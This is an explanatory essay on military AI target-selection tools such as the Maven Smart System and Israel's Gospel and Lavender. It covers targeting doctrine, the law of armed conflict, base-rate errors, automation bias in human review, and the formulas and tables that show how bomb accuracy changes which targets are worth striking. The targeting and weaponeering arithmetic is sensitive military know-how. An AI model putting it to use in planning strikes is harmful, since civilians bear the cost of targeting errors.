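# Military target-selection tools and who decides how they are used

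## What is a target-selection tool, and what does it mean to lose control of one?

A target-selection tool is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a military and leaves the order to strike to a person. It uses sources such as satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted communications and location data. It is a type of decision-support system, which informs a military decision without carrying it out. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that armed forces have used simple versions for decades, for instance to detect aircraft in air defence. Private companies build many of the newer versions, which learn patterns from large amounts of data.

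The people who build a target-selection tool seldom choose what it helps to destroy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that engineers from Palantir, a data company that works for the Pentagon, demonstrated in June 2025. The software searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. Palantir wrote the search, but the customer chooses how far from the target to look, which data to use and how many times to run the check. An engineer could make the search twice as fast, or add phone-location data that shows where civilians are, and still have no say in whether a commander looks 50 metres out or 500. A better search may lead a commander to spare a school, but it may also give the commander enough confidence to approve a strike they would otherwise have delayed. Engineers who train software to recognise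 vehicles, or who make bombs more accurate, also have no say in how commanders use their work.

### From a sighting to a strike

Under *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine for all US services, the commander of a joint force first sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. Staff then study the enemy's forces and infrastructure and nominate targets, analysts work out which weapons would have the desired effect, and the commander assigns forces. Units plan and carry out the missions, and the staff assess the results. Targets that the staff know about early enough go through this whole cycle.

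Some targets turn up too late for the regular planning process and go through a compressed sequence, sometimes in minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides that sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A service instruction from June 2026, *Support to Unit Level Targeting*, still uses this doctrine as guidance.

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck that may carry a rocket launcher. For this find step, someone must already have decided where to point the camera and what to look for. To fix the target, staff turn more sensors on the truck until they have confirmed what it is and where it is. They then track it, and if they lose sight of it, they may have to identify or find it again. In the target step, they choose a weapon, check the legal and policy restrictions, and obtain approval. This step can take the longest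 because it has so many requirements. To engage, they confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to the crew. Finally, they assess the damage and decide whether to recommend another attack.

Software can help at any of these points. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, says the sorting of people and objects into targets and non-targets happens mainly in the find and fix steps. Wolf finds few signs that states intend to let software decide the earlier question of which classes of people or objects the law allows a military to attack at all.

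One check in the target step that recurs throughout the debate over these tools is the no-strike list, a military's register of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. Its entries can be out of date, which is one reason Palantir offers to search other data alongside it. The list also doesn't match the law exactly. NATO (2022) records a reservation to its targeting doctrine noting that a site may be listed for policy reasons, so attacking a listed site is not always unlawful. More importantly for civilians, attacking a school that is missing from the list can still be unlawful.

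A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm a planned strike will do to civilians and civilian property. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners modelled how the choice of weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day would change that harm. The estimate can only cover the civilians the planners know about. If they have mistaken an apartment block for a barracks, the forecast may be worthless even if the arithmetic is correct.

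### Tools that recommend and weapons that select

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A target-selection tool recommends targets, but a person must act on a recommendation before there is a strike. Diplomats and scholars have argued about autonomous weapons for years, notably at the United Nations, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think this debate has overshadowed other military uses of AI that might prove more influential.

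They are also wary of the word "support", which implies that the software strengthens human judgement. In many reported cases it seems to have weakened it. An officer who must clear a long list before the end of a shift has the same formal authority to reject a recommendation as one who has an hour and the underlying evidence, but is much less able to use it well. The legal line between tool and weapon is clear enough, but how much it protects anyone depends on the officer's working conditions.

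### Accurate weapons on the wrong targets

Accuracy is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. The usual measure is circular error probable, the radius of the circle around that point within which half the weapons land. Precision is the broader ability to find the right target, hit it and limit the effects. The international lawyer Michael Schmitt complains in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law* (2005) that people often mistake accuracy for precision.

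His examples come from two American-led wars. In Afghanistan, coalition aircraft twice bombed warehouses of the International Committee of the Red Cross. In Iraq in 2003, the coalition tried repeatedly to kill the country's leaders from the air and failed. The weapons were very accurate in both cases. But the coalition had misidentified the warehouses and then communicated badly, and its intelligence on the leaders' whereabouts became outdated too quickly to be useful. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was a similar failure, because American planners mistook the building for a different one.

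The most serious recent case is the missile strike of 28 February 2026 on a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, which killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children (Michigan Public, 2026). WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites people familiar with a preliminary military investigation, who said that US Central Command had relied on coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. If that is right, a more accurate missile would still have hit the school, because the error was in the data used to set the target.

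Unnamed officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology such as the Maven Smart System, a military platform for analysing intelligence. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had still not formally released any findings. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The officials' early account fits a longer pattern described in an essay from Georgia Tech (2026), which attributes the successes and failures of decision-support systems in war more to organisation than to technology and warns that AI can amplify an organisation's biases.

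Public language tends to hide the difference between accuracy and precision. Terms such as "surgical strike" shape how people understand and justify violence, according to the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). The term "precision strike" usually refers to the kind of weapon a military used, not to how carefully anyone checked the target's location.

### The legal duties of an attacker

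Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out three duties in the law of armed conflict that apply directly to the choice of targets. The United States has not ratified it, but Schmitt treats distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty. Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is probably customary law too.

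Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Suppose an army truck carrying ammunition is parked outside a bakery where people are queuing for bread. An attacker may aim at the truck, but never at the bakery or the queue, and may not shell the whole street because the truck is somewhere in it.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on the truck, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Forty deaths for one load of ammunition would very probably fail that test. The number of dead does not settle the matter by itself, because the test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time and, as Schmitt puts it, the standard is "excessive", not "extensive". He also concedes the central difficulty, that there is no common unit for civilian lives and military gain.

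Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians. Here that would mean checking that the truck holds ammunition and not flour, waiting until the queue has gone, or using a smaller bomb. The law requires only feasible precautions. Wolf takes this to mean weighing the civilians a step would save against its military disadvantages, such as delay or a missed target. Feasibility also depends on equipment, so a military with good sensors and software has more ways to check and a heavier duty to do so, although no rule obliges a state to buy such equipment.

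The term "dual-use" has two unrelated meanings in this field. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and the term comes up in arguments over who may buy it. The language model Claude is an example, since the public uses it for everyday work and, according to The New York Times, it also works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A dual-use object, which comes up in arguments over what an air force may bomb, is a place or facility that serves both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station that supplies a hospital and a radar site. Its military use can make it a lawful target, and the harm to civilians who depend on it then counts in the proportionality test.

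### Four powers over a tool

Someone with full control of a target-selection tool can set its purpose and thresholds, approve strikes and withdraw the tool. Different people can hold these four powers, and a person can lose one while keeping the others.

Political leaders and senior commanders decide what a campaign is meant to achieve, and the importance of every target depends on that purpose. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a target matters only so far as it enables enemy capabilities or actions that the commander needs to affect. So if a new commander wants to cut off a city instead of an army, the same target-selection software will put different bridges at the top of its ranking.

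A threshold is the number that turns a tool's output into a decision. Many tools score how closely a person or object matches a pattern, and someone must decide what score is high enough. Wolf gives an example in which 99 per cent of the people who fully match a pattern are fighters, but only half of all fighters fully match it. Among 1,000 fighters, requiring a full match would yield a list of about 505 people, 5 of them civilians, and would miss 500 fighters. If a lower threshold included 900 of the fighters, and nine in ten people on the list were fighters, the list would grow to 1,000 people, 100 of them civilians, without any change to the code. Wolf leaves this trade-off to the commander, who has to quantify both kinds of error before deciding whether a stricter threshold is feasible.

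Other thresholds concern expected deaths. In Iraq in 2003, the Secretary of Defense had to approve any strike expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike on a high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions this change along with the military's reply that its analysts make the final call and comply with the law. Governments and commanders normally set such limits, but suppliers have some influence because they decide which settings exist and what the software shows the person adjusting them.

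The power to approve a strike can be held at different levels of the chain of command. Under American doctrine the joint force commander may delegate it to the air commander, who may pass it to the officer running current operations, and in some cases it is passed to the aircrew. Certain sensitive targets need approval from someone above the joint force commander. Early in the Afghan war a four-star general had to approve every bomb, according to David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations there. Deptula thinks such limits also lead to deaths, and blames them for a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Aircrews can also hold back when a strike is allowed. In 2010 the F-16 pilot Houston Cantwell and his wingman saw gunmen in an Afghan town firing on an American convoy. The rules allowed them to bomb the buildings, but they didn't because they feared killing civilians,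 and a gunship silenced the positions 15 minutes later.

The military that has bought a tool normally holds the power to withdraw it. The supplier shares that power only if the contract lets it end the service, or if the tool depends on computers or updates that the supplier controls. For most builders, losing control means that the customer holds all four powers once the software is delivered. Commanders can also lose control, when their officers keep approving strikes but no longer have the time or information to reject one.

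## How do these tools turn data into a list of targets?

The Maven Smart System is the target-selection tool that outsiders know most about. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that computers could search drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google worked on the early software but left after its staff protested, and Palantir then built the platform that officers use today. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Project Maven as the wider programme, which also produces software for recognising objects, and the Maven Smart System as the platform that displays the results. People who say "Maven" usually mean the platform.

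Every US regional command uses Maven, and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The number of users is less certain. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), gave a figure of more than 25,000 accounts in *The AI War on Iran*, a Democracy Now! interview from the fifth week of that war. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 users by applying Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months to a figure from May 2025. Manson's figure is safer to use because the CSIS estimate depends on Palantir's account of its own growth.

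### From sensors to labelled objects

Before software can flag the truck that may carry a rocket launcher, a sensor has to record it and someone has to connect that sensor to Maven. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. The sources include drone video, satellite pictures, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. They produce far more than people can look at. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

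At this stage, commanders and intelligence agencies decide where to point the cameras, which feeds to share and how often to check old records. Palantir can connect a database of known military sites to the map, but it can't detect whether the agency that owns the database has checked an entry in the past ten years. That weakness appears to have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

The next step is computer vision, software that learns from labelled pictures to recognise objects in new ones. On a Maven screen, yellow boxes mark the objects that the software has found in a drone or satellite feed. Companies that have built the software include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Clarifai, a New York startup.

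The builder's most important choice is the set of labels. The military had wanted software that could tell men, women and children apart, but Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft early on found finer categories too difficult and cut them to two, people and vehicles. Experienced analysts could tell whether a man was carrying a weapon or a basket of groceries on his shoulder, sometimes from as few as three pixels, but the software couldn't. A model with two labels may be right every time it marks a "person" and still not help an officer meet the legal duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. Manson adds that the models have improved a good deal since then.

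More than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. In later tests, which became public in early 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that did most to develop the platform.

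Small design details also affected what analysts could see. Manson, interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, describes early software that assessed each video frame separately, which made labels flicker on and off until analysts stopped using it. The developers also had to decide whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob. A blob could cover something an analyst needed to see, such as a weapon on the person's shoulder.

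Analysts also have some control over detection, because Maven's users can choose which recognition software to run. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) found that soldiers switched programs off when they noticed the accuracy falling. In one case, a change in the weather made the results worse, and the soldiers worked with the developers to correct the problem. They could do this only because they were checking the labels against the pictures.

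### One map and a ranked list

Maven puts the labelled objects on a single map with everything else the military knows about the area. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff previously used eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* gives an example of how Maven combines information. If someone in Iran writes on the messaging app Telegram that a missile launcher has just passed their house, Maven can match the message with satellite data on emissions from Iranian military radios. Neither clue alone would justify a strike, but an analyst can use the two together to work out where to look.

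The gain depends on the clues being independent. If the Telegram message and an informant's report repeat the same rumour, their agreement adds nothing. Tools of this kind attach a confidence level to each target, and that level depends heavily on how the builder combines evidence. An analyst can correct for a shared origin only if the screen shows where each item came from and the analyst has time to look. Manson notes that Maven tags every piece of data, which at least makes this check possible.

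Someone then has to nominate targets from the objects on the map. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a simple version of this step in a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the program sent a message to a rocket launcher.

In a real campaign there are thousands of candidates, so their order matters more. A commander at Central Command asks for options in a given scenario, such as an attack on nuclear sites, and the intelligence staff assemble a database of possible targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officers using the version of Maven used in Iran could request lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have the software rank them by strategic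 importance. After a strike, the software could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. In principle the commander decides what counts as important, but if the staff rely on a default setting, the software's builder has made that decision.

One country can nominate targets while another decides whether to fire. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, American staff used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest", a term meant to keep the United States from looking like a party to the war. The Ukrainians decided whether to fire, but they chose largely from targets the Americans had selected. The Americans sent 267 points of interest on the busiest day. In one case, Ukrainian forces hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had told them about it.

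### What Claude did in Maven

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, onto the classified networks where Maven runs. CSIS describes two main uses for a language model there. Officers can ask the system questions in ordinary English, and the model can look for patterns across thousands of detections that computer vision has made.

Reports disagree about how directly Claude was involved in choosing targets. In The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*, two people familiar with the system said that Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets for the Iran campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) notes that The Wall Street Journal also listed target identification among Claude's uses. But Emil Michael,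 the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS News that the department used Claude to synthesise documents and help with logistics. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that made the other parts of Maven easier to operate and did not recommend targets. The Economist adds that Claude had no part in geospatial work such as identifying objects.

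These accounts may differ less than they seem to. Suppose an officer asks for a list of every missile battery within range of a port, with the most dangerous first. Computer vision has already found the batteries and a database already holds their coordinates, so the language model only has to interpret the request and order the results. Witnesses could reasonably describe that as either providing an interface or suggesting targets. But the order affects what an air force hits first, so calling the model an interface doesn't show how much influence it had. Nobody has published the records of requests and answers that would.

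Language models apparently made Maven much faster. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had them and 5,000 afterwards. Her book attributes a similar fivefold gain in speed to an unnamed official. Both figures describe what the system can handle, and an air force may strike far fewer targets.

The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude after a contract dispute. In September 2026, Michael said that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that officers were using ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). These accounts conflict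 unless the later use was outside Maven.

### Weapons, protected sites and the final approval

Once staff have nominated the truck, Maven's recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and launchers available to strike it. In Pentagon demonstrations, a user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A specialist called a weaponeer decides which munition suits the target. Older software simulates the blast, heat and fragments, and draws the affected area on the map as a jagged shape that officers call a "splat".

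The order of that ranking can affect civilians. If an aircraft with a large bomb is five minutes away and another with a small bomb is fifteen minutes away, a list sorted by time puts the large bomb first. The weaponeer can still choose the small bomb, but the builder and the officers who configured the list have already made that choice slightly harder.

When checking for protected sites, Palantir's software always searches the no-strike list, and the customer decides what else to search. An optional AI feature looks through photographs, videos and reports for signs of civilians who would not appear in any official register, such as families sheltering in an empty building. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, users confirm or reject each finding and can then add it to the check. An analyst who rejects a correct finding may therefore leave those civilians out of the check and every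 later step. An official told The Economist that Central Command's civilian-harm team, which does related work by hand, was down to a third of its earlier size.

The commander or a delegate gives the final approval. Lawyers review targets, but a former American commander told The Economist that they explain the consequences and leave the decision to him. A Maven user can select a detection, choose an aircraft and order the strike from the same screen.

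According to The Economist, people approve every target in both the American and Israeli forces, except in extreme cases such as air defence against many incoming missiles. But they do less of the work that leads up to approval. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers had identified six points in the decision cycle where a person took part. With Maven, computers replaced the person at three of these points, and the person only supervised at a fourth. Her count dates from 2023 and 2024, before language models became a regular part of the system.

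### How much faster?

The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from Probasco's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The study found that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. They also watched one of the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which troops find targets, choose among them and eventually fire live rounds at practice targets.

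That finding measures output per person in an exercise, using practice targets with no families living in them. An efficient cell could still be wrong more often than the old one, and the comparison would not show it. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later Central Command, judged the project by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco left out the details of how the system works because the military was still using it.

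Other estimates for the same war differ greatly. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has cited a classified study in which staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which sells the software, says that about 1,000 targets in 2003 took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in Iran in two weeks. By his numbers, each target took less than a thousandth of the labour. Savings of ten times, a hundred times and more than a thousand times can't all describe the same task.

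The strike totals for the Iran war are firmer. Central Command said it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. By the 32nd day the administration had counted 11,000, and on 8 April the White House gave a total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, or about a third of the first day's total. Planners had prepared many of the first day's targets long in advance.

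CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which is hard to assess without knowing the baseline. American aircraft flew around 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day of serious fighting in 2003, according to The Economist. A sortie is not a target, but the older system does not seem to have been especially slow to start. Manson, who has reported on Maven for years, cautions that the 2026 total is not necessarily the result of AI. The number of aircraft and missiles available also matters.

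Army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, while a cell of 20 people dividing them evenly would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Israel had wanted a faster supply of targets since its 2006 war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, when generals complained that their "bank" of targets had run out. Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, extended the air force's methods for tracking missile batteries to every kind of target. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the military exhausted a list of targets in Gaza that had taken years to compile, then used AI tools to keep up the pace of strikes, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

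Most of what the public knows about these tools comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His 2023 article *A mass assassination factory* describes Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said before the war that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that some targets were out of date. When strikes killed civilians, the analysts often found that Hamas had once used the building but had moved out, and that families had moved in. The military rechecked its targets from time to time, but not often enough.

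Lavender produces a list of people. Abraham described it in April 2024 from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The software learned the characteristics of known members and looked for them in others, using signs such as shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. A separate tool, Where's Daddy, tracked people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their family homes, where the air force could then bomb them.

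According to the officers, the military authorised wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. Reviewers then spent around 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The military would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior member and more than 100 for some senior commanders. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions a stricter limit of 15 for a high-level operative. The New York Times separately reported in December 2024 that officers had authority to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike.

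The Israeli military rejects this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

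Both sides agree that the database existed and that analysts used it, but they disagree about whether it effectively chose people and how carefully anyone checked. The officers gave detailed testimony and say they did the work themselves, but they are anonymous, and outsiders have not seen the records. A log of how long each name stayed on a reviewer's screen would help resolve much of the disagreement.

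If the officers are right, people chose nearly all the figures that made Lavender so deadly. One officer said the number of names changed constantly because it depended on the threshold the military set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, police officers and civil defence workers began to appear on the list. Commanders also set the permitted number of civilian deaths and decided how much checking to require, and officers chose whom to enter into Where's Daddy. An attacker could also respond to an alert that a man has come home by waiting until he leaves. Nobody set the error rate directly, but it depended partly on the threshold.

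The same military built and used Lavender, so this is not a case of a supplier losing control to a customer. An Israeli source told The Economist that AI can help a careful intelligence officer reduce civilian harm, but that it will also help an officer who only wants more targets.

### Why a low error rate can still produce many wrong names

A tool's error rate can mean either the share of innocent people it flags or the share of flagged people who are innocent, and people often confuse the two. The second can be much higher than the first when the people the tool is looking for make up a small share of the population (what statisticians call a low base rate).

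In an example with invented numbers, a territory has 1.1 million adults, 30,000 of whom belong to an armed group. A tool flags 90 per cent of the members and 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Adults | Share flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30,000 | 90% | 27,000 |
| Everyone else | 1,070,000 | 1% | 10,700 |
| Total | 1,100,000 | 3.4% | 37,700 |

The tool correctly excludes 99 per cent of the people who don't belong to the group, but 10,700 of the 37,700 people on its list, or about 28 per cent, are still non-members. This is because non-members far outnumber members, so even 1 per cent of them is a large number of people.

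If the same tool screens 1,000 people seen at a training camp, half of them members, it flags 450 members and 5 others, so only about 1 per cent of the names are wrong. The software is the same, but the user has chosen to search a group where members are common. A builder's test results are therefore little help in judging a list until someone knows whom the user screened.

The 90 per cent reported for Lavender is the share of selected names that were correct, because staff checked a sample of names the software had already selected. Applied to 37,000 people, it would mean about 3,700 wrong names. In the invented territory, the tool would have to flag fewer than 0.3 per cent of non-members to get down to one wrong name in ten. The figure also describes the list only as it stood when staff drew the sample. If the military later lowered the threshold for selection, as the officers say it sometimes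 did, the share of wrong names probably rose.

### What a human approval is worth

Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that a person who reviews every name would catch these mistakes. It is people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence, or their own judgement, points the other way. One officer who used Maven described agreeing with its detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality".

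That officer may have been right every time. A long run of correct suggestions is a good reason to trust a tool, but it also leaves a reviewer badly prepared for a wrong one.

Holbrook and colleagues tested this kind of trust in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 people acted as drone operators. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again, unmarked, and had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. Although the researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, participants reversed their answer in most cases when it disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than chance.

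The participants were not trained officers, and they saw the pictures so briefly that their memories were weak evidence. An analyst with ten minutes and the original video would have better grounds for resisting the tool's recommendation, but an officer with 20 seconds is in a position closer to theirs.

Experience with AI seems to help people judge its advice, though not steadily. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers worse at catching errors if it gives them confidence in the tool without showing them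 how it fails. The soldiers who switched off Maven's weaker detection software had learned its faults by working with it over many exercises.

Even well-trained officers are limited by the time they have to review each name. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours. A military that wants the longer review has to assign many more people to it or accept a shorter list, and either choice sacrifices some of the speed it bought the software for.

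Nobody outside the military can do this calculation for the American strikes on Iran. Manson told Hendrix that to judge whether officers vetted targets properly, people would need the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. The number of sources matters as much as the time, because a reviewer who sees only the tool's picture, label and confidence level may look longer and still reach the same answer. To notice that a building changed hands years ago, the reviewer needs something the tool didn't use, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street.

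## How does greater accuracy change what is worth striking?

For most of the history of bombing, commanders left many targets alone because destroying one could take hundreds of bombs. Guided weapons cut that number to one or two. They can spare the people who live around a target, but they also make it worthwhile to attack targets that commanders used to ignore. Civilians are safer overall only if guided weapons spare more of them at the old targets than they kill at the new ones.

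### How many bombs a target takes

The number depends on the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius within which half the weapons land. Suppose a bomb destroys its target if it lands within a distance R of the aim point. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a set of teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the chance that a single bomb will do so:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

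If R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is, by definition, one half. If R is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and the chance is about 94 per cent. The formula assumes that the bombs scatter around the aim point in a normal distribution (a bell curve) that is equally wide in all directions.

Each bomb misses with probability 0.5^((R/CEP)²). If the misses are independent, the chance that n bombs all miss is that number multiplied by itself n times. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, the attacker must bring the chance of missing with every bomb down to 10 per cent. That takes 3.322 × (CEP/R)² bombs, rounded up. For a target that a bomb must hit within 10 metres, the results are:

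| CEP | Chance that one bomb hits | Bombs needed for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.7% | 333 |
| 10 m | 50% | 4 |
| 5 m | 94% | 1 |

The number of bombs needed depends on the square of the CEP, so halving the CEP cuts that number to about a quarter. Using more explosive also helps, but much less. In Washburn's measure of a nuclear arsenal's power against hardened targets, doubling the yield of every weapon multiplies the total by 1.6, while halving every CEP multiplies it by 4.

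The calculation fails when all the bombs share an error, such as a wrong target location. Washburn notes that they then land close together in the wrong place. Dropping more bombs on the same point achieves little, and making them more accurate only makes them land closer together.

### From 9,070 bombs to two

*Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, by the air power historian Richard Hallion, gives figures for what an air force would have needed for a 90 per cent chance of hitting a target from medium altitude with unguided 2,000-pound bombs. The target measures 60 by 100 feet, about the size of a large house and its garden. The figures are calculations, not counts of bombs dropped.

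| War | CEP | Bombs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 ft (1,000 m) | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 1,000 ft (300 m) | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam | 400 ft (120 m) | 176 | 44 |

Between Korea and Vietnam, the CEP fell by a factor of 2.5 and the number of bombs by a factor of 6.25, which is 2.5 squared. The CEP for the Second World War also fits the bombing results from the autumn of 1944, when only 7 per cent of the US Eighth Air Force's bombs landed within 1,000 feet of their aim points. By Washburn's formula, that implies a CEP of about 3,100 feet.

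Individual raids could be even less accurate. In the summer of 1944, 47 American bombers set out to destroy the Yawata steelworks in Japan with 376 bombs. Only one bomb landed in the target area, and it hit a powerhouse 3,700 feet from the aim point.

Guided weapons already existed by then. In September 1943 a German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with a radio-guided bomb, but such weapons took decades to become routine. Hallion illustrates the change with a German power plant measuring 400 by 500 feet. To be almost certain of hitting it twice, an air force would have needed 108 bombers, 1,080 airmen and 648 bombs. In the 1991 Gulf War, one aircraft with two laser-guided bombs could do the same job.

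### Targets that become worth a bomb

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a tail kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. In 2005 Schmitt put its price at roughly $20,000 and its CEP at about 20 feet (6 metres). By the formula, one JDAM has about an 85 per cent chance of landing within 10 metres of its aim point. If two are dropped, the chance that at least one lands that close is 98 per cent.

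Suppose an unguided bomb costs $3,000, an invented figure, and has a CEP of 100 metres. Hitting a small fuel store would take 333 of these bombs and cost about $1 million, while two bombs with guidance kits would cost $46,000. A commander who thinks the loss of the store would hurt the enemy by $200,000 would attack it only with the guided bombs. The same is true of any similar target worth between $46,000 and $1 million. Since an enemy has many more sheds, trucks and small depots than refineries, the list of worthwhile targets can grow a great deal.

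Greater accuracy saves aircraft as well as bombs. Dropping 333 bombs would take 84 aircraft at four bombs each, the load in Hallion's figures for Vietnam, and every aircraft needs fuel and a crew and might not come back. *Targeting and Humanitarian Law* describes a similar change in the era of strategic bombing, when civilians were in danger partly because they lived near "lucrative, and now viable" targets.

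The supply of guided weapons still limits what is worth striking. Boeing argues that the cost of seekers, the parts that home in on a target, restricts how many of these weapons the military can buy (Scanlon 2026, *Boeing unveils cheap radar seeker built from off-the-shelf parts*). If so, a cheaper seeker will further lower the threshold for what is worth striking.

When destroying a target takes only one or two bombs, finding it becomes a larger share of the work. An air force with plenty of accurate bombs can run out of places to aim them, as the Israeli generals did in 2006, when their bank of targets was empty. Target-selection tools make the bank easier to refill, so they add to the effect of guided bombs.

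### Paveway and the politics of limited strikes

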